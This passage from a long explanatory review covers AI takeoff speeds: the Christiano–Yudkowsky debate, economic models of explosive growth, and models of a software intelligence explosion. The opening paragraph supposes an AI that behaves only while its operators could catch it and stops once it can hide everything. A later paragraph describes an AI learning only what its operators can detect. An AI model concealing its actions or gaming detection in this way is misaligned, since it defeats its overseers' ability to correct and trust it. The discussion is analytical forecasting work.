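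They also disagreed about whether nearly finished technology has nearly the full effect. Yudkowsky could not think of an earlier cryptocurrency that had almost all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A small gain in an AI's skill can sometimes change its behaviour completely because of the situation it is in. If it can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators, it has reason to behave because they would probably catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

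In reply, Christiano imagined AI gradually taking on more AI research until people and AI together make progress twice as fast as people would alone. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He argued that AI overtakes people in this work when it is about as fast as they are, so at that point it needs something like a year, not a few weeks, to double its impact. If one system could explode in a day, a system from years earlier could have exploded in a month, and would have done so first. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the rate of AI progress this way, and asked what a graph of it would show on its vertical axis. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task was falling.

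The speed argument also assumes that somebody builds the earlier system. Yudkowsky thought this overlooked what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, important facts that people could discover but few know. He argued that a well-funded field can neglect the one approach that works, and that the Wright brothers built their aircraft outside the main effort to improve transport. Christiano expected trillions of dollars to go into AI, leaving few big gains for a small project to find cheaply. He attributed the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers. Six days later, in a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump. In a November conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave a new example, EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games. He thought that, if the reports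 were true, it refuted Christiano's view of progress at the frontier.

The historical record is more mixed than either man's examples. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of another of the 2021 discussions, cites an AI Impacts study that found ten large, well-supported jumps in 38 technological trends. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so this isn't a typical rate. A commenter who tried to correct for this selection estimated 24%, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that the starting estimate for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%.

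Some of the jumps came from thresholds. Aircraft improved for years before one could cross the Atlantic nonstop, and by then they were so much faster than ships that the record crossing time fell abruptly. General intelligence could have a threshold like this. Shah objected that nuclear weapons used entirely new physics, which gave people a reason to expect a jump, and he saw no equivalent reason for AI.

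Christiano was less sure of gradual progress than his role in the debate suggests. At about this time, he gave a 30% chance to fast takeoff, as defined by his output test, and a 10% to 20% chance to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined.

### Bets and evidence before the end

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could win a bet against this only if the world ended first. Yudkowsky said that such growth would look like the start of Christiano's prediction coming true if AI clearly caused it and it wasn't a rebound from a pandemic.

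Christiano later looked to AI revenue for evidence that would arrive sooner. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff think that general AI systems will earn between $10 million and $10 trillion a year just before it, with each tenfold step equally likely. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a fast takeoff, a third of that range is ruled out, and the odds of a slow takeoff rise by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, two thirds of the range is ruled out, and the odds are three times their starting value.

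A critic replied that the theory of fast takeoff predicts nothing about the revenue of systems that aren't on the path to AGI, just as the conservation of energy predicts nothing about how quickly tritium decays. Christiano answered that any claim about takeoff speed also implies that earlier systems won't transform the world. He was right, but this means that only very large revenues would be clear evidence against a fast takeoff. Someone can consistently expect AI to become as important as the internet and a later system to take off abruptly.

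### Whether warning would bring a good response

Yudkowsky also doubted that the turmoil of a slow takeoff would improve safety much. Christiano had written that people would probably already be alarmed by the time extremely powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to the Covid pandemic, which had arrived in fairly predictable waves. Governments were alarmed, but American drug regulators kept working slowly, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He thought people who worry about AI were assuming the public would react as they would.

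He expected something similar inside AI companies. When an AI first avoids actions its operators would consider bad, they will probably be pleased, thinking it has learned what they want, but it may have learned only what they can detect. He thought that even if they recognise the danger and stop, they won't know how to align the system, and someone else will carry on.

The pandemic is good evidence that a visible threat doesn't automatically produce sensible policy. It is weaker evidence that warning is useless, since governments did restrict daily life on an enormous scale and pay for vaccines. Christiano had promised only more opportunity for a good response. The two views still imply different priorities for safety work. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises these as hard technical problems for a fast takeoff, and governance and institutions for a slow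 one.

### From output to capabilities

The word "slow" also caused confusion. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024) describes having long assumed that it meant a takeoff that took more calendar time. A gradual takeoff might well take less, because AI would be helping to build better AI from an early stage. Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. These terms still leave the timing open, since smooth progress could go from useful AI to superintelligence within a year if all it took was a rapid increase in computing power.

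*Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but very steep. The article discusses an Open Philanthropy report by Tom Davidson that measures takeoff by capability, from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could do all of them. Davidson expected this to take about three years. Slides on the same model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguish how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows.

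Defining takeoff by capability suits people who expect superintelligence soon. Christiano's slow takeoff requires weaker AI to be widely used for long enough to double the economy, and if superintelligence is only three years away, there may not be time. AI could still pass through many intermediate levels of capability in those three years, and researchers could study each one. Cotra's measure of how many years of technological progress fit into one calendar year also separates AI capability from economic output, as does the 2026 RAND report.

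The new definitions haven't produced a common vocabulary. An AI safety textbook by the French centre CeSIA calls a takeoff slow if capabilities improve gradually over months or years, but Bostrom called a takeoff of that length moderate. Capability is also harder to observe than output. Somebody has to judge which tasks an AI could do if firms were free to use it, and the developer may be the only one able to test the AI.

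## Economic models of growth when AI can do most work

Christiano expected AI to speed up growth well before it became overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky expected growth to stay ordinary until then. Economists have modelled the conditions under which growth would speed up. Most of the models below imply that output could grow explosively if AI replaced human labour completely. The models differ on how soon that could happen and how much the remaining human jobs would slow growth in the meantime.

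### When investors can buy workers

A simple production function shows why labour matters so much:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7.

Output (Y) depends on technology (A), capital such as machines and buildings (K), and labour (L). Investors can build more capital and pay for research, but they can't produce more workers. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23% (2^0.3 = 1.23). Research improves technology, but with diminishing returns. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate which implies that doubling research spending raises technology by about 25% in the long run (2^0.32 = 1.25).

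If AI can do every job, L includes AI workers, and investors can double those as well:

| What investors double | Output afterwards |
|---|---|
| Capital | 1.23 times |
| Capital and research | 1.54 times |
| Capital and AI workers | 2 times |
| Capital, AI workers and research | 2.5 times |

As long as labour is fixed, doubling all other inputs yields less than twice the output. That isn't enough to pay for the next doubling, so growth slows and comes to depend on how fast the human population increases. Once investors can buy AI workers too, doubling all inputs yields 2.5 times the output, which is more than enough to pay for another doubling. Investors can use the extra output to buy more AI workers, who produce more output and more ideas, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. In the model, output becomes infinite on a definite date, though physical limits would prevent this in practice.

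In a second model by Erdil and Besiroglu, growth could be explosive even if technology does not improve. Growth depends on how much people save and what an AI worker costs. If people save 20% of output, and $15,000 buys the computing power to do one person's work, output grows by about 30% a year. At $150,000, growth is only 6%. The $15,000 figure combines hardware prices of the time with a guess that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and it assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain. The model treats depreciation as small. If computers and other capital wore out at 10% a year, 30% growth would fall to 20%.

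Tom Davidson had made a similar case in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, growth accelerated for most of history because richer societies had more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop ended around 1900, when richer families stopped having more children, but AI workers could restore it. They report that Davidson tentatively estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if developers build sufficiently advanced AI. In their own review, they considered nine objections and estimated about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100.

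### Tasks that depend on one another

Machines took over more and more work during the twentieth century, but American growth stayed close to 2%. A model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998 implies that growth should have risen. In the model, long-run growth per person is g / (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the importance of the tasks that machines do. With g at 1%, growth is 1.5% when α is one third, 2% when it is a half and 10% when it is 90%. Capital's share of income should also have risen with α, but it stayed fairly stable.

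Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain this by treating tasks as complements, so that having more of one makes up only poorly for a shortage of another. The standard way to write this is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With two equally important tasks, X₁ and X₂, it is

Y = (½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

Suppose that machines do X₁ and people do X₂, and that both start at 100. The machines then improve while X₂ stays the same:

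| Output of the automated task | Total output, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 125 | 133 | 141 |
| 1,000 | 134 | 182 | 316 |
| 100,000 | 135 | 200 | 3,162 |
| unlimited | 135 | 200 | unlimited |

When σ is below 1, total output has a ceiling, and the first tenfold improvement in the machines raises output most of the way to it. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at X₂. The production function in the previous section and Hanson's 1998 model both have σ = 1, so neither has this ceiling.

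Automation also frees workers. If those who used to do X₁ move over and double the output of X₂, the ceiling doubles too, to 269 or 400. Automating a task frees its workers only once, but Aghion and colleagues show that this can produce steady growth if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. In their example, capital's share of income settles at about a third and workers keep the rest, even as the share of tasks done by workers shrinks towards zero. This is an example of Baumol's cost disease. Whatever improves quickly gets cheap and shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming did, so most spending ends up on whatever improves slowly.

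The economist Matt Clancy explained the steady growth of the last century in similar terms in a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, *The Great Inflection?*. In his example, machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, which frees 1% of the workforce for the remaining tasks, but new ideas become 1% harder to find. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2%.

### Forecasts from weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford use this mechanism to make forecasts. They call the slow tasks "weak links" and set σ at 0.3. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are mostly below 1, and in their model these should be upper bounds on σ. They also point out that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, that share should have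 risen.

If machines became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of output, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. All cognitive labour is about a third of the economy by their estimate, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by 19%. With σ at 0.75, the same change would more than triple output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones's later journal article also finds a 19% gain, but from automating half of all inputs. That result fits the formula if σ is 0.2.

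"Nothing else changed" is a strong assumption, because it leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, they would double the labour in those jobs, and the gain with capital fixed would be about 48% instead of 19%. That would be an enormous change for the people involved, but the gain would still happen only once.

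Jones and Tonetti base their growth forecast on a history of automation, which they built by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that minimum gap in improvement rates would be 0.1 points instead of 3.6.

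They then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. In their other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An updated version in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk given in May (Jones 2026), puts growth at 13% in 2040.

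Whether growth eventually explodes is less certain than these dates suggest. If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes when

(h + x / (1 − σ)) / g > 1,

where h is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), x is the automation rate and g is the initial growth of total output (3%). An automation rate of 1.7% puts the left side just below 1, and a rate of 1.75% would bring it to 1. ChatGPT's estimates can't possibly be that precise. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti had their main case above the threshold, and in the March draft it falls slightly below. The near-term numbers moved much less, with the gain by 2060 falling from 19% to 13%. So the model supports a slow start, given its assumptions about automation, much better than it supports any view of what comes later.

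### Acemoglu's low estimate and faster scenarios

Some forecasts are lower still. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, according to Jones and Tonetti. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, explain the method, which adds up the cost savings on each task, weighted by the task's share of the economy. For labour this comes to

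productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × share of those actually done with AI × saving on each.

Acemoglu's estimate is small because it is the product of several fractions. For example, if labour's share is 60%, AI affects 20% of tasks, firms use it for a quarter of those and it saves 25% on each, the gain is 0.75%, or less than 0.1 points a year over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 points a year. The method is reasonable for AI with known abilities, but it takes those abilities as an input. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) objects that low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4, not later ones.

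Korinek and colleagues put different abilities into one model to see what follows by 2030:

| Scenario | Output in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output grows 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Tasks are still complements, with σ at 0.5. The model leaves out rapid progress in robots, and faster research contributes very little by 2030. Jones is an author of both this paper and the one that forecasts 2.5% growth for 2075. Weak links therefore keep growth near 2% only if automation is also slow.

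*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review, is designed to calculate the pace of automation instead of assuming it. In the model, research makes chips and software more efficient, cheaper computing lets AI take over more tasks, and the additional output pays for more computing. Developers have to divide their computers between training new systems and running existing ones. Expanding computing or other capital quickly costs extra, so investors can't add a billion AI workers at once, as they could in the simple production function. Users choose the assumptions, and the model projects output, consumption, investment and automation under them, so it doesn't give a single forecast. Korinek and colleagues group it with studies of growth driven by AGI, whose projections far exceed the forecasts that banks and consultancies were making in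 2023.

### Regulation, experiments and robots

Clancy and Besiroglu debated the obstacles that such models simplify or leave out. They assumed AI that can do most or all of what people do, and defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for a decade. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", none of them decisive alone.

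Regulation was one of these. Firms need licences to practise medicine or law, approval to sell drugs and permission to build, and Clancy expected democracies to update such rules slowly. Besiroglu replied that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, so enforcing limits on AI would require surveillance on a possibly unprecedented scale. The potential gains would also give people a strong reason to remove or evade the rules, and workers whose labour had lost its value might have little political influence to defend those rules. This is a strong argument that governments would struggle to stop people from building AI, but a weaker one that they would struggle to regulate its use, because a new drug would still need approval however little the AI cost to train. Clancy also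 pointed out that the political part of the argument assumes AI has already become very powerful.

Physical experiments take time, however capable the researchers are. Diseases have to progress, crops have to grow, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can test it. Besiroglu thought a thousand times more research effort would shorten many of these delays. Engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, AI could design more informative experiments, and simulations could replace some experiments. Clancy considered this speculative. Parallel tests should work well when researchers are choosing among designs they can already describe. They help much less when the design of each test depends on the results of the last, or when researchers need to know a drug's effects on people after ten years.

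Most jobs also involve doing something in the physical world. Clancy didn't assume that robots would be capable enough to do them, and suggested that a robot might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because the data would arrive only that fast. A manufacturer could, however, copy what one robot learns to all the others. Besiroglu expected investors to concentrate on automating whatever AI couldn't yet do, because that work would become relatively expensive. Clancy agreed about the incentive but pointed out that it had existed throughout the twentieth century, as wages rose, without speeding up growth. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines replaced small pieces of production and needed costly changes around them, while AI with human abilities could take over many tasks at once.

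Besiroglu also argued that bottlenecks could make the eventual acceleration more abrupt. In the two-task example with σ at 0.5, if the automated task has reached 100,000 while the human task is still at 100, total output is about 200. If machines then learn to do the second task equally well, output can rise to 100,000, a 500-fold increase. In practice the increase would take time, because capital would have to spread across both tasks. Even so, an economy held back by one remaining bottleneck could look almost ordinary shortly before growth accelerated sharply.

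### Where the forecasts part

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. O'Neill and colleagues attribute it largely to different expectations about AGI, which most AI researchers expect and most economists don't. The second explanation seems more basic, because weak-link tasks slow the economy only while machines can't do them. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth explodes once machines do everything, and Besiroglu accepts that explosive growth most likely needs full or accelerating automation.

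A simple calculation shows how much each assumption matters. Start with people doing every task, let machines take over 75% or 99% of tasks with unlimited productivity, and spread the workers evenly over the rest. If nothing else improves, average growth during the transition is:

| Time the transition takes | 75% automated, σ = 0.3 | 75%, σ = 0.5 | 99%, σ = 0.3 | 99%, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
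| 10 years | 22% | 32% | 93% | 151% |
| 30 years | 7% | 10% | 25% | 36% |
| 100 years | 2% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

Substitution between tasks affects growth less than how many tasks machines take over and how quickly. Actual growth would be lower than these figures because the remaining jobs also need land, energy and equipment. The table also shows why Clancy and Besiroglu could appeal to the same theory in their debate while disagreeing about the speed of automation. Clancy thought history pointed to a transition of about a century, and Besiroglu expected most of it to take a few decades at most.

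Delays in adoption lengthen the transition without capping output. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years in turning investment into AI workers reduced growth only slightly. Longer delays, such as the decades factories took to reorganise around electric motors, would turn explosive growth into a fast but manageable expansion.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) applies this reasoning to Jones's forecasts. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour around 2030, and the world economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy and similar inputs would then limit growth, and σ between human tasks would no longer matter. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs, such as running a kindergarten or calming a confused dementia patient at night, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor replies that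 people might keep some of these jobs, but not the jobs that industrial expansion depends on.

That reply is stronger as a warning about power than as a forecast of total output. If people spend most of their income on human care and teaching, those sectors will make up most of measured output and growth will look slow. But a company or an army that runs its own mines, factories and robots can expand without those services.

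### What the models leave out about safety

Most of these models leave out the possibility that AI could do serious harm. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks among the forces they omit, so the prosperity in their extreme scenario is not evidence that such rapid change would be safe.

A delay in explosive growth would not necessarily give humanity more time to deal with the risks of AI. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar by Jones and Tonetti, suggests that weak links might delay explosive growth by 75 years and give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and existential risk. But the delay comes from tasks such as nursing and rewiring houses, and an AI could attack computer networks or help design a virus without being able to do either. Ordinary growth figures also wouldn't show that the world was on the slow path. The scenarios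 of Korinek and colleagues diverge almost entirely after 2027, and they say that the muted effects on jobs so far fit either a modest change or the very beginning of an extreme one.

O'Neill and colleagues argue from the forecasts of fast growth that an economy devoted to endless growth rewards speed and profit over safety, and would lead to AGI being trained to pursue growth too. They want caps on resource use, public governance of AI as a commons, and tools that support people rather than AI agents that act for themselves. Their point about competition is plausible, but states may race for military reasons whether or not they care about growth, as Shulman argued about rich countries.

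Jones himself reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Balsinde's. In the abstract of the paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can be very costly. Suppose that in the two-task function σ is 0.5, the automated task is at 1,000 and the human task is at 100. Doubling the automated task then raises total output by 5%, while halving the human task cuts it by 48%. Jones gives the examples of a criminal or terrorist using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

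In his May talk, Jones added that AI companies racing one another don't bear all of the risk they create. He said it was easy to justify spending $100 billion a year on safety in the United States, about a third of 1% of output, and asked whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to subsidise safety work.

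## Whether AI research could accelerate ahead of the rest of the economy

Jobs such as nursing and rewiring houses may limit total output for decades, but they don't slow a company that uses AI to write code and run experiments on other AI. In 2008 Hanson called locality the sticking point in his dispute with Yudkowsky, and neither man had data on it. Economists and forecasters have since made part of the dispute possible to estimate by asking whether progress would keep speeding up once AI does the research, even if the developer gets no more computer chips. Such a speedup is called a software intelligence explosion. It could be quick because a developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas a chip factory takes years to build.

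### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given computer. Research improves it at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β).

R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52% faster, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

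g = δ × R^λ / A^β.

With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as software improves. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β).

Progress therefore speeds up if λ/β is above 1, stays exponential if it equals 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go like this:

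| Doubling | β = 0.4, so λ/β = 1.5 | β = 0.8, so λ/β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| Sixth | 6.0 | 24.0 |

In the first case, the equation gives infinitely good software in just under eight years. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how sharply. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.2, the ratio would still be 1.5, but software would have to double ten times, instead of five, before the doubling time halved.

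The same condition affects how far one developer can pull ahead. Suppose two developers have equal computers, learn nothing from each other, and are six months apart. In the accelerating case, the leader's software is 1.4 times as good as its rival's at first and 3.2 times as good after ten doublings. In the slowing case, the lead shrinks from 1.5 times to 1.1 times. Leaks and copying, Hanson's main reasons to doubt a local takeoff, would narrow the gap in both cases.

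The ratio plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's return on reinvestment, but researchers can estimate it from history. If software has been improving at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, so

λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy used a broader model that included chips, spending and the wider economy. It defined takeoff as the transition from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" meant that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

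Davidson measured the distance between these points in effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. For the largest training run, this is

software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent.

His best guess was that the end point needed 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting point, though he found anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. He then estimated how long developers would take to cover that distance:

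| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Rising human investment only, in a simple calculation | 8 years |
| The same, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| With AI also speeding up research and growth | 5 years |
| Median when the inputs vary | 3 years |

A tenth of his simulations gave less than about ten months, and another tenth gave more than twelve years. He expected the further step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year.

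The three-year figure depends heavily on the size of the gap, for which Davidson had only weak evidence from biology and machine learning. The model also assumes that 2020's algorithms could have produced AGI with enough computing power, and it leaves out delays in deployment. Later work mostly drops the 20% starting point. Some starts from fully automated AI research, and some uses measured rates of progress to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough yet.

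### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

Daniel Eth and Davidson took the first of these approaches in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They found that software in several areas of AI had probably improved faster than the number of human researchers had grown. In their model, this means the first AI able to do all AI research could produce dramatically better AI within months, without extra computing power.

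Other researchers have estimated the same ratio. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares their results, which include work by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Davidson and Thomas Houlden:

| Field and researchers | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
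| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields, Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 |

Most of these figures are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The estimates are probably too high if they count only people as research effort, because laboratories were also rapidly adding computers for experiments, and some of the progress came from those.

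If the central estimates are right, AI progress could accelerate sharply. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there are no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation of AI R&D. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

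In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulated AI progress with computing held fixed and the supply of AI systems doing research growing with software quality. They assumed that half of recent AI progress had come from software and half from extra computing. They expect a significant extra acceleration at about the time AI overtakes the best human scientists, and describe this as a middle position between dismissing a software intelligence explosion and expecting extremely fast and sustained gains. They acknowledge that guesswork strongly influences the results.

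In March 2025 Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* put the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%. It gave about 65% to the loop in which AI designs better chips and 80% to the one in which AI helps produce more of them. By these estimates, the two chip loops are more likely to sustain acceleration, but they are slower and depend on factories that outsiders can see.

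*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, is the best-known prediction of how fast AI could advance through better software alone. It starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, this AI arrives in March 2027. The median forecast is that superintelligence would follow about a year later, with wide error margins, even without an increase in the computing power used for training.

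The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which replaced an earlier model in December 2025, puts full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. This change delays the start of takeoff but does not necessarily slow it. If AI helps little until it can do nearly everything, people may also get less warning before takeoff.

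### Better AI researchers and more of them

The simple condition treats many poor researchers as equal to one good one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computing students would match the researcher who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per computer. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computers over more and more tasks.

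Tadepalli estimates a return for each, and both must exceed 1:

- **Efficiency.** Tadepalli's pooled estimate is that AI gets about 2.5 times as much work from a given computer each year, while laboratory staff grows about 2.4-fold. In continuous growth rates, the return is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.
- **Capability.** The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. This has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, and estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously needed people. The return comes to about 3.5.

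When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only the return on efficiency fell short. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency is also the least certain input, and learning its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

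The capability estimate may be too high, because METR's tasks are much shorter than months-long research projects. If long projects make up a larger share of AI research than of the test, each doubling of the time horizon automates less of the research. However, even with Tadepalli's least favourable figure for the spread of task lengths, the capability return is about 1.4 if the other inputs stay the same, whereas the efficiency return has no such margin.

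### Experiments, training runs and stubborn tasks

AI researchers need computers for testing ideas as well as for thinking. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work besides final training runs. Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and experiments, so that R = √(researchers × experiments). If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 41%, and λ/β has to exceed 2 before progress accelerates. None of the central estimates in the table is that high. If researchers and experiments are instead strong complements, adding researchers without adding experiments eventually raises effort by almost nothing.

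Nobody knows how much the supply of computing power would limit AI research. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily laboratories can replace computing power with labour, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps if researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in a large model.

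Some evidence suggests that better algorithms often can't make up for a lack of computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that most past algorithmic progress has helped mainly large models. In an extreme case, new algorithms would stop helping until the developer had more computers. But developers may have found such algorithms because they expected to keep scaling up. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work without larger models.

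Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some large runs. The equation for dA/dt assumes that every improvement immediately helps produce the next one, but AI improves in steps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each step takes the generation time. He shows mathematically, without fitting any data, that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, AI can't become infinitely good by a fixed date, however much each generation gains.

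Suppose each generation of AI is twice as good as the last, and the first takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into a year. If no generation can take less than a month, only four are finished in the first year, and the AI becomes 16 times as good. But twelve more are finished in the second year, which make it another 4,096 times as good. A minimum training time therefore prevents infinite progress, but the change is still too fast for a parliament to follow.

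Ord expects, roughly, that growth will speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a fast exponential rate once the generation time stops falling, and level off when the software approaches some limit. Developers can also save time by improving an existing model instead of retraining it from the beginning, but it is unclear how much they can improve it this way.

Philip Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) adds that a company may be unable to use all its AI researchers at once. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test improvements in sequence. In Trammell's model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for dividing and combining their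 work. If those tools improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer, and if they improve more slowly still, growth becomes faster without continuing to accelerate. AI agents that share the same code and memories should be easier to coordinate than people, but they also tend to make the same mistakes.

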